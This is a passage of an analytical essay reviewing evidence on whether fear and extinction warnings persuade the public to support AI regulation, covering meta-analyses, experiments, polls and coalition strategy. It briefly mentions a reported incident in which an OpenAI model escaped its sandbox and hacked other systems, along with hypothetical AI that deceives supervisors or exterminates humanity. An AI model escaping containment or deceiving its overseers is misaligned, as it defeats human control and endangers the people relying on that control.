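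Fear appeals worked about twice as well when they included a statement about efficacy. This supports Witte's model only in part. Some versions of the theory predict that fear appeals without such a statement will backfire, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found that these also had a positive effect on average. They found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

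Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of efficacy. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. The overall effect was similar, at 0.31. Fear appeals were stronger when they explained that the recommended response works, but telling people they could carry it out made no measurable difference.

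| What the fear appeal included | Effect with it (*d*) | Effect without it (*d*) | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| A statement that the response works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| A statement that the audience can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

In a small experiment on HIV, Smerecnik and Ruiter told some people that condoms prevent infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom. Fear strengthened the first group's intentions by 0.76 standard deviations and weakened the second group's by 0.19. Each comparison involved only 30 people, so these figures are rough.

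In a message about AI risk, regulation is the proposed protection, as condoms are in a message about safe sex. A campaigner who describes the danger should therefore also explain how testing or licensing would reduce it. There is less evidence for assuring listeners that they personally can make a difference, but that result is tentative because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that independently varied self-efficacy (whether people can take the action) and response efficacy (whether the action works) and measured intentions or behaviour.

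Critics think fear works only when efficacy is high. In a 2013 meta-analysis of behaviour, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found an average effect of 0.11, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. Strong threats did better when people had high efficacy of both kinds, but that finding came from six comparisons. Kok and colleagues later concluded that fear appeals are effective only in very rare cases. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, their conclusion revived a dispute that dates back at least to Higbee's 1969 review.

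The dispute is partly about what counts as success. People who change their attitudes often don't change their behavior, and researchers rarely measure whether they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of those studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

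It isn't clear how well this applies to AI policy. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's data were about health. For messages about the environment or society, the category nearest to AI, they found an effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for a similar category, perhaps because they included attitudes as an outcome. Both figures come from only about a dozen comparisons. The difference suggests that fear may affect people's opinions about a public problem more than their willingness to act on it.

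Comparing highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones is a more direct test of doom rhetoric. Tannenbaum and colleagues did this using only experiments with at least three levels of fear. The difference was −0.05, so extra fear made little difference on average. If the same is true of AI, a speaker who calls it a serious danger will persuade about as many people as one who predicts that everyone will die. But this result comes from 21 samples, and its confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt by a meaningful amount.

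### Frightening and hopeful articles about AI

Johanna ran the most direct test for AI for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and described it on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

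The fearful article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 2% of the control group rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. Readers of the fearful article were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low. Fear was the main reason for the change, but readers also found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

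Johanna then asked whether people would support a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Support was higher in all three reading groups than in the control group. It was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three reading groups were not statistically significant. According to the forum's automated summary, the hopeful article created greater support for regulation, which overstates this result.

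The experiment might have missed a real difference. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 300 people. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, but would miss a difference of 0.1 about three times in four. So a hopeful article could be slightly better or slightly worse than a fearful one, and a study of this size would probably not show it.

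People who felt more afraid while reading were more likely to support regulation, even though the fearful article was no better at raising support. Johanna's analysis suggests that the hopeful article made up for arousing less fear by being more credible and by making regulation seem more effective. This fits the meta-analyses, which found that fear appeals worked better when they said the recommended response was effective. But fear may not have caused the support, because Johanna randomly assigned which article people read, not how afraid they felt. Someone already worried about AI would probably feel more fear when reading any of the articles and would also be more likely to want regulation.

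Fear worked better when the proposed policy was more drastic. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Readers who felt more fear tended to support the pause more, while those who felt more hope tended to support it less. This makes sense, because readers who learn that researchers are making progress on safety have less reason to want an emergency stop. These results are the best experimental evidence pause advocates have for frightening people, although this pause was short and a long one might need a different argument.

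All the articles warned of catastrophe, so the experiment doesn't show whether people need to hear about catastrophe at all. It shows only that, once they have heard about it, they may not need to be left frightened to support a regulator. Testing whether extinction is a better subject than jobs or children requires messages with different themes. Other researchers have compared 18 such messages.

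Johanna also used only one article for each tone, and a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness, pointed out that the articles might have differed in ways unrelated to emotion. She admits that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods. Her result on regulation is a reason to doubt that fear is essential, but it is weak evidence that hope works better.

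### News about everyday risks

Very short messages about AI do little to change opinion, even when they mention the end of humanity. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested one-sentence descriptions together with pictures. The negative description warned that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 59% among those who read a positive description and 58% among those who read neither.

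Longer articles have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans and gave some of them a mock news story of just over 400 words. One version described how AI could improve jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. The other covered the same topics but described harms, such as more surveillance and students who never learn to write well. People can worry about these near-term harms without believing in superintelligence. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

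On seven-point scales, readers of the risk article rated AI's likely effects on daily life 0.80 points lower than the control group did, and federal regulation 0.21 points more important. Readers of the benefit article rated AI's effects 0.40 points higher than the control group did but wanted regulation just as much.

An article about near harms can therefore raise support for regulation without mentioning extinction. The effect was small, about a quarter the size of the change in beliefs about AI. Many people who become more pessimistic about AI may already favour regulation or not trust the government to do it well. The size of the effect doesn't show whether messages about near harms persuade people better than messages about extinction, because Johanna asked a different question about a different policy.

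The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. That is a sensible way to test how an article affects its readers, but most people scrolling past a headline about AI don't read the article. The risk article also lowered trust in science by 0.22 points, which campaigners might not want, while making people more inclined to think that scientists should understand possible problems before releasing more AI.

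Another experiment tested messages about AI's effects on the environment. Negative information raised support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies of AI-enabled technology. It made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist.

### A doom argument in front of a live audience

None of these articles was as blunt as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. On 11 March 2026, Soares made the book's case to about 180 people at Harvard. He spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, discussed the arguments with him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

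*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports matched survey answers from 89 people. They were asked before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because the average estimate rose by only about 6 percentage points and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them.

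People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Too few experts took part for their result to mean much, because the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people. Still, the blunt arguments didn't put off most of the newcomers who answered both surveys. After an hour of hearing about extinction, none of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject thought extinction less likely than before.

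But the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people who found that title ridiculous probably stayed home. Before Soares began, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement.

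The study also had no control group. People who answer the same question twice in one evening may change their answer because they have had time to think, or because they suspect that the speaker wants a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but can't remove. They could have randomly chosen half the audience to answer the second survey before the talk instead of after it. The difference between the halves would then have shown the event's effect.

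Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the results would overstate the event's effect. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when the discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

Nobody asked the audience about a law, so even a perfect version of this study couldn't show whether frightening messages raise support for regulation. Agreement that AI risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. But someone who strongly agrees might want a treaty, more research funding or no particular policy.

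### Gloomy messages about climate change

Climate change is a better comparison than smoking because, like AI risk, it is a problem individuals can't solve alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, intended to make people feel bad. The control group read a literary passage.

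Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and support for policies such as higher carbon taxes. They also decided whether to share a fact about climate change and diet on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching through numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page they finished, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Writing a letter to a child of the next generation raised support for climate policy the most, but only by 2.6%. Among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, the gloomy message reduced support for policy.

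The gloomy message also reduced tree planting, as did three other approaches, including the letter that raised policy support the most. All of them took a long time, so participants may have had less patience left for the numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 approaches increased planting, but the gloomy message did not. Doom may also make people feel that small efforts are pointless, as Witte's model predicts for people with low efficacy.

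A frightening video that millions share may help campaigners for strict AI laws by putting AI on the political agenda, even if most viewers do nothing else. But campaigners who need volunteers to spend weekends at town halls can't assume that people who share a video will turn up. The tree-planting results are only a rough guide to that sort of commitment, because planting trees is neither political nor social.

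Sceptics may be less of a problem for AI campaigners than for climate campaigners. Americans have argued about climate change along party lines for decades, but researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that AI is not a polarised issue. That could change if one party takes up the risk of extinction as a cause and the other starts to mock it.

The climate project also gives a reason to distrust confident theories of persuasion, including those of the two camps Scott Alexander described. In a linked study, academics and members of the public tried to predict how well the approaches would work in the United States. The academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did. But neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would have any effect.

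### Lasting effects, salience and votes

In the AI experiments, people answered soon after reading an article or hearing a talk, and no follow-up weeks later was reported. This is normal for the field. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis of delays, about four-fifths of the samples had measured the effect on the same day, and only 27 of 244 had waited more than two weeks. The effects in those 27 were no weaker on average, which is mildly encouraging for campaigners. But many were health studies, and a smoker sees cigarettes every day, while a voter may go months without a reminder of a warning about superintelligence.

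The experiments also provide little evidence about salience, or how AI ranks against other issues. A survey about AI makes everyone think about AI, but in real life AI competes with other issues for attention. Imagine that an article raises support for licensing from 65% to 72%, but 1% of voters call AI their most important issue before and after reading it. The article would look successful in the survey, but a senator worried about re-election could still ignore AI. Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract people from near-term harms compare worries about different AI risks, so they don't show how AI ranks against housing or health care.

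This gap is serious because many people who use doom rhetoric hope to change the salience of AI risk. A survey about support could miss the main benefit of extinction warnings if they turn a weak preference into a reason to vote, and their main harm if they make people avoid the subject.

The closest Johanna came to measuring political behaviour was asking whether people intended to look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. Readers of both the fearful and the hopeful articles had slightly stronger intentions than the control group. She didn't check whether anyone had the conversation. A better test would send randomly chosen voters different messages, count how many contacted their representatives or came to a meeting, and survey them again some months later about which issues would decide their vote.

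People in these studies also heard little from the other side. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections, but in the article experiments people read a single account of AI. In a real campaign, a company would reply that the danger is exaggerated or that a strict law would help China. If readers already consider a fearful article less credible, as Johanna found, such a reply might hurt it more than it would hurt a moderate article. The reply might also fail, if the alarming article is what people remember. An experiment would have to show people both the warning and the reply to find out.

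The public has also changed since most of this research. In Johanna's control group, hardly anyone rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high. By October 2025, nearly half of American adults thought AI was very or extremely risky for society. The two questions differ, so the numbers don't measure a trend. But campaigners can no longer assume that their audience is hearing about the danger for the first time. In the Harvard study, people who already knew the arguments well changed their estimates least.

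## Which other messages have been proposed, and do they work better?

Campaigners for strict AI rules have proposed several messages that don't lead with extinction. Some leave catastrophe out, while others mention it later or more calmly. In 2025, when researchers asked Americans to rank messages about AI, jobs and children came first and existential risk came last. But people don't always act on the message they rank highest, and jobs looked like a weaker choice in two later experiments that offered people real petitions.

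### Jobs, enemies, incidents and airlines

The most popular alternative is to start with near-term harms, usually jobs or children. In the AI Now Institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*, a campaigner says AI has to become an issue that affects people's "material lives", not "this abstract tech thing over there".

Other campaigners talk about misuse. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which wants Congress to pass AI safety laws, says in the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* that powerful AI "cannot fall into the wrong hands". This kind of message can still warn of mass death, for example from a pathogen that terrorists design with AI. But the threat comes from people, and voters already expect governments to protect them from human enemies.

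Opponents of regulation appeal to national security too. Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that regulation could make America lose its lead over China. This argument may not work well on voters. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters, who still preferred rules when the question mentioned that trade-off.

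A campaigner can also describe something an AI system has already done. In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they felt about what they were hearing. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a story in three parts appealed to men and women of both ideologies. It began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. The last part was about future catastrophes.

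So campaigners may be able to start with near harms and end with catastrophe, rather than choose between them. But focus groups are small, and approval of the whole story doesn't show that the ending helped, since a version that stopped after the sandbox incident might have done just as well.

The most ordinary message treats AI as a product. Sample wording on the anonymous website SafeToSay points out that airlines, drug companies and electricians all have to meet safety standards. People can accept this comparison without believing anything unusual about AI, and it fits what they already want. For the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies:

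| Choice | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The comparison with airlines helps campaigners who want testing or licensing. It is less useful to those who want a halt, because safety standards are meant to let planes keep flying.

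The wording of the policy also affects these numbers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for oversight was lowest, at 59%, when the question was about national-security testing, in which government experts would check whether models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. That doesn't make security the weakest argument, because the questions differed in the policy they described as well as the reason for it.

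### Amodei's advice against doomerism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks people should keep warning about catastrophe but change how they do it. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, tells readers to "avoid doomerism", by which he means both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He argues that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they used language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

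Amodei also wants speakers to admit uncertainty, since AI may not advance as fast as he expects and the dangers he describes may never appear. He wants governments to start with limited rules that impose as small a burden as possible and go further if stronger evidence of danger emerges.

Amodei's own language is a lot like that of the people he criticises. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He writes that a competent security official would probably tell the head of state that this was the "most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". He also imagines AI systems that exterminate humanity because people eat animals, or because the systems have concluded that they are playing a video game.

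The main difference is that Amodei calls humanity's odds good and says misalignment is neither inevitable nor even probable from first principles. But doom rhetoric can emphasise how near catastrophe is rather than how likely, and he says powerful AI could be one or two years away. His essay is therefore closer to doom rhetoric than his advice suggests. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarised the essay as a warning against both doomerism and dismissing the risks.

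The blogger Zvi objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei positions himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and "strik[es] down anyone who speaks too plainly". Amodei also has a commercial interest in limited rules, because strict ones would constrain his company.

The experiments on fear give Amodei's advice about tone some support, because frightening people more didn't reliably persuade them more. But the experiments didn't vary whether the speaker admitted uncertainty, and admitting it is the part of his advice that most clearly separates him from Yudkowsky.

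### Three barriers to extinction messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make a detailed case against leading with extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank called the Centre for Future Generations. They take existential risk seriously and want laws that reduce it. They just don't think that warning the public about extinction will produce those laws, and they give three psychological reasons:

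- *Mortality avoidance.* According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious. They protect themselves by avoiding or dismissing the reminder and holding more tightly to what they already believe.
- *Exponential growth bias.* People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. If AI systems start improving AI, progress could accelerate in this way, and a scenario such as *AI 2027* will seem unrealistic to people who expect steady change.
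- *No personal reference points.* People remember and engage with information more easily when they can connect it to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Most people can imagine losing a job, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. *The Terminator* gives them something to picture, but may also make the danger feel like fiction.

The lack of personal reference points is the most convincing of these explanations. Mortality avoidance doesn't fit some of their own examples. They say the public has shown intense interest in teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and those stories are about death. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion. They say it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That explains why the film felt real, but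 not why so many viewers were willing to think about dying.

People can worry about a machine that won't switch off without understanding exponential growth, even if exponential growth bias might make them think that dangerous AI is decades away. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% said Congress should make sure somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to produce high numbers, because some people agree with whatever they read. Still, these answers are hard to explain if the whole subject is too abstract for most people.

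Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these barriers affect responses to messages about AI, but they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. That claim was too strong, since Johanna's fearful article had already made readers more worried about existential risk, and extinction warnings were widely reported less than a year after the paper appeared.

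Their other evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in May 2023, but at a very low level, and the first global summit on AI safety that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose at the same time. This suggests a particular tragedy can lead people to look for a political remedy. But someone frightened by an extinction warning might search for something other than "AI extinction", and Trippenbach and colleagues describe search data as a limited measure of public interest.

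### The test of 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

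They used a method called *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each person sees a few messages at a time and picks the most and least compelling. Suppose three people see the same four messages and answer like this:

| Person | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Extinction |
| Ben | Children | Extinction |
| Carla | Jobs | Weapons |

A simple way to score each message is

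$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most} - \text{times picked as least}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

Jobs gets 2/3, children 1/3, weapons −1/3 and extinction −2/3. From Ana's two picks, the researchers learn that she ranks jobs first and extinction last, but not whether she prefers children or weapons. The method also stops people from rating everything highly, which is a common problem when researchers ask for marks out of ten.

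In the real test, each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, enough to rank these particular messages fairly precisely.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did very well, and the three on that theme had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest score. For jobs and children, simply stating the risk worked better than telling an emotional story or saying that many people agreed.

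The messages about weapons also concern mass death, yet they scored higher, which suggests that the size of the disaster isn't what puts people off. A terrorist with a weapon may be easier to picture than a hostile machine. If so, campaigners who want to talk about catastrophe could do better by starting with misuse. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect, however, that worries about global security at the time raised the score.

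Young adults disliked the extinction messages less than other people did. Existential risk ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most groups. These detailed results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what could be said about it. One message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real did so badly that it pulled down the mental health theme's average score. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Different extinction messages might also have scored differently. Testing 20 more of them might settle this, but asking thousands more people about the same three wouldn't.

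### From rankings to action

MaxDiff compares messages only with each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some message has to come last even if all of them are persuasive. If everyone ranked jobs first and extinction last, the two messages would get the same scores whether the extinction message was nearly as persuasive as the jobs message or not persuasive at all. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure whether any message changed readers' views.

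In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. So about as many people worry about losing control as about jobs, even though they prefer the jobs message when they have to choose.

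An average ranking can also hide a committed minority. If 990 people out of 1,000 preferred the jobs message but did nothing, while the other ten preferred the extinction message and started a local campaign group, the jobs message would easily win the test even though the extinction message produced all the activists. Something like this may have already happened in AI safety. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger moved members of that community to act, and suggest that such people are unusual. Even if they are, they can still start a movement.

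Another problem is that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their job worries with political action, because they often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. Children may be a better theme in this respect, since participants repeatedly brought up the deaths of Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, as the worst that could happen.

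People are also not very good at predicting what will motivate them. For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with the climate group Extinction Rebellion to test Facebook advertisements on more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some urged people to attend local events and others politely invited them. Messages that people had said would motivate them did worse in the field, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues asked their respondents to make the same kind of prediction.

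Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, set out to measure action more directly. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a "mobilization gap" between people's concern about AI and their willingness to act. In March 2026 the group reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction the lowest, at 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, but that total combines people who read about different harms.

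Extinction therefore came last in two countries and with two different methods. That makes it fairly likely that most people find it less motivating than near-term harms, at least when they read a short text about it. There is much less agreement about what should replace it. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in Britain, and Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included the environment among their six themes.

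Another experiment is worse news for campaigners who want to talk about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. It tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation, and checked whether people signed petitions on Change.org. The narratives shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but, overall, made them less likely to take political action. They also reduced support for the more extreme petitions. A plain warning about layoffs might do better than these competing narratives did.

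### A message about electricity

A more careful study has also tested how the environmental message affects attitudes. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text saying that AI could save energy in buildings, a negative text describing its electricity use and carbon emissions, or nothing. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered predictions about how each text would affect people.

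On scales from −100 to 100, the negative text made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points worse than in the control group. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from a control average of about 42. The effect on policy support was less than a fifth as large as the effect on beliefs, which is similar to the pattern for the mock news story about everyday risks. That story moved support for federal regulation by about 3.5% of the length of its scale, compared with 2.7% for the negative text.

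The evidence for the effect on regulation is not strong. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. That is reasonable when researchers have registered their prediction in advance, but the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in an ordinary two-sided test.

People who read the negative text, which was about energy, also became gloomier about AI in general. Their expectations for its effect on humanity fell by 10.5 points. Expectations for their own lives and work fell by nearly six points, but those drops disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues left out statistical controls. So a message about one near-term harm may make people more receptive to warnings about others.

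The experiment doesn't show whether a message about electricity use would help campaigners who worry about catastrophe. The question was about environmental regulation, and someone who wants data centres to use less electricity might not care whether anyone tests a model for bioweapons. Nobody read a text about extinction, so the results also can't show that electricity is a better subject than extinction. They do show that a message about a nearer harm can move opinion on AI policy a little.

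### The case for a broad coalition

Some campaigners think the search for the single best message is a mistake. They want AI safety groups to help people with different worries campaign together. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that conversations about extinction among rich men in San Francisco won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. A march against the AI race in that city in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy expects worries about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw more people.

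McCoy's argument is mainly about power. AI companies have money and access to politicians. Leading the Future, a network of political campaign funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Researchers worried about extinction can't match that, but unions, parents and residents' groups have members who vote. McCoy also thinks these groups have a common cause, because they all object to a few investors and executives gaining enormous, unchecked power.

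The forum essay *We are fighting a shared battle* had made a similar point earlier, that the same companies are responsible for whichever danger people worry about. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also treats the concentration of power as common ground and urges campaigners to go to town halls, unions and churches. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network and cares most about extinction, told Transformer that campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination".

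From the Seismic Foundation's survey, Trippenbach and colleagues identified two groups that were worried about AI and unusually willing to act. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are about 20 million educated, politically active people across the five countries who use AI a lot but fear for their jobs. "World Guardians" are about 31 million people who are generally richer and slightly older, and who worry more about society than about their own work. They are already concerned about AI making decisions in war, so some may not need to hear about jobs first. But the message test used a separate sample, and its results don't show which messages work best on either group.

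If these people joined, they would still have to want policies that reduce catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think that can happen through "spillover". If a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, legislators might require safety testing before release and independent audits, impose legal liability, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could later use the same rules and institutions against more severe risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause.

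### When recruits want something else

Spillover isn't guaranteed, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall once it has won parental controls or age limits. Parents might reasonably be satisfied with those, but age limits would do nothing about a model that a company uses only internally to speed up its research. A testing law would reach further if it covered such models, but testing for conversations about suicide won't necessarily show whether a model can help make a pathogen or deceive its supervisors. The law would have to require those tests too, and parents have no particular reason to insist on them.

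The gap is wider for messages about jobs. A worker who fears automation may want retraining, unemployment pay or limits on layoffs. These could be good policies, but none makes an advanced AI system easier to control. National-security and product-safety messages fit better because they lead directly to testing and security standards. A message that recruits fewer people may therefore work better if those people want the law campaigners are seeking.

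In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the commentator Leicht thinks any broad movement is likely to drift away from catastrophic risk. To attract enough people, it would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment, inequality and big technology companies. Those causes are easier to explain and more politically attractive, so they could become the movement's main focus. Politicians could then satisfy the public's demand for AI regulation with popular measures that do little for safety.

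Leicht adds that useful safety policies change as the technology changes. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he argues, its main demand would already be unworkable. Movements find it hard to drop a demand because members see that as betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and check whether fewer people die. But nobody can measure whether a law has prevented extinction, so AI campaigners would have trouble convincing members that a new demand was better than the old one.

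This objection applies to movements built on doom rhetoric too. Leicht, writing just before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, cites its title as an example of how simple a mass movement's claims have to be. A group that has told its members that everyone will die unless development stops will find it hard to settle for an audit law.

McCoy answers that Congress will act on AI anyway, and whoever is organised at that point will shape the law. If the group worried about catastrophe stays away to keep its message pure, he told Transformer, "its concerns will be left out". That is a good reason to take part in the politics of jobs and child safety, but it doesn't show that coalition partners will defend rules on catastrophic risk when a deal requires concessions.

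Some potential partners don't want to join. Brian Chen, policy director of the research group Data & Society, argues in *The Siren Song of AI Safety* that people who care about AI's real-world harms should resist "AI safety" as a political banner. He fears it would produce a bureaucracy of audits and evaluations that leaves companies free to keep taking people's data. He also worries that campaigners' focus on catastrophic risk will crowd out his own cause, just as those campaigners worry that their partners' causes will crowd out theirs.

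Leicht would rather have many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. His example is Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder for other causes to take over, and a mistake by one does less damage to the rest. They can help each other in individual fights without agreeing on everything. But if each group asks only for its own law, the demand for rules on catastrophic risk still has to come from people who believe in that risk.

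Campaigners could reduce the mismatch by telling recruits about catastrophic risk once they have joined. The story Engagious tested follows a similar order, moving from current harms to an incident and then to catastrophe. Researchers could test this approach by recruiting people through their concerns about jobs or children, telling a random half about the larger risks, and later asking both halves to support a testing law that does nothing for jobs or children.

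## Why do some advocates insist on stating extinction risk openly?

Some campaigners think anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone should say so from the start, to legislators as well as to the public, rather than recruit people through worries about jobs and tell them about extinction later. Most of them expect openness to work better than softer messages, and some think it is right even if it doesn't.

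### Saying what one believes

Nate Soares made the best-known case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), published three months before his book with Yudkowsky. He thinks many people who fear superintelligence talk about something else because they expect their real worry to sound absurd. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official had a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI might wipe out humanity, and said the process could start in as little as three years.

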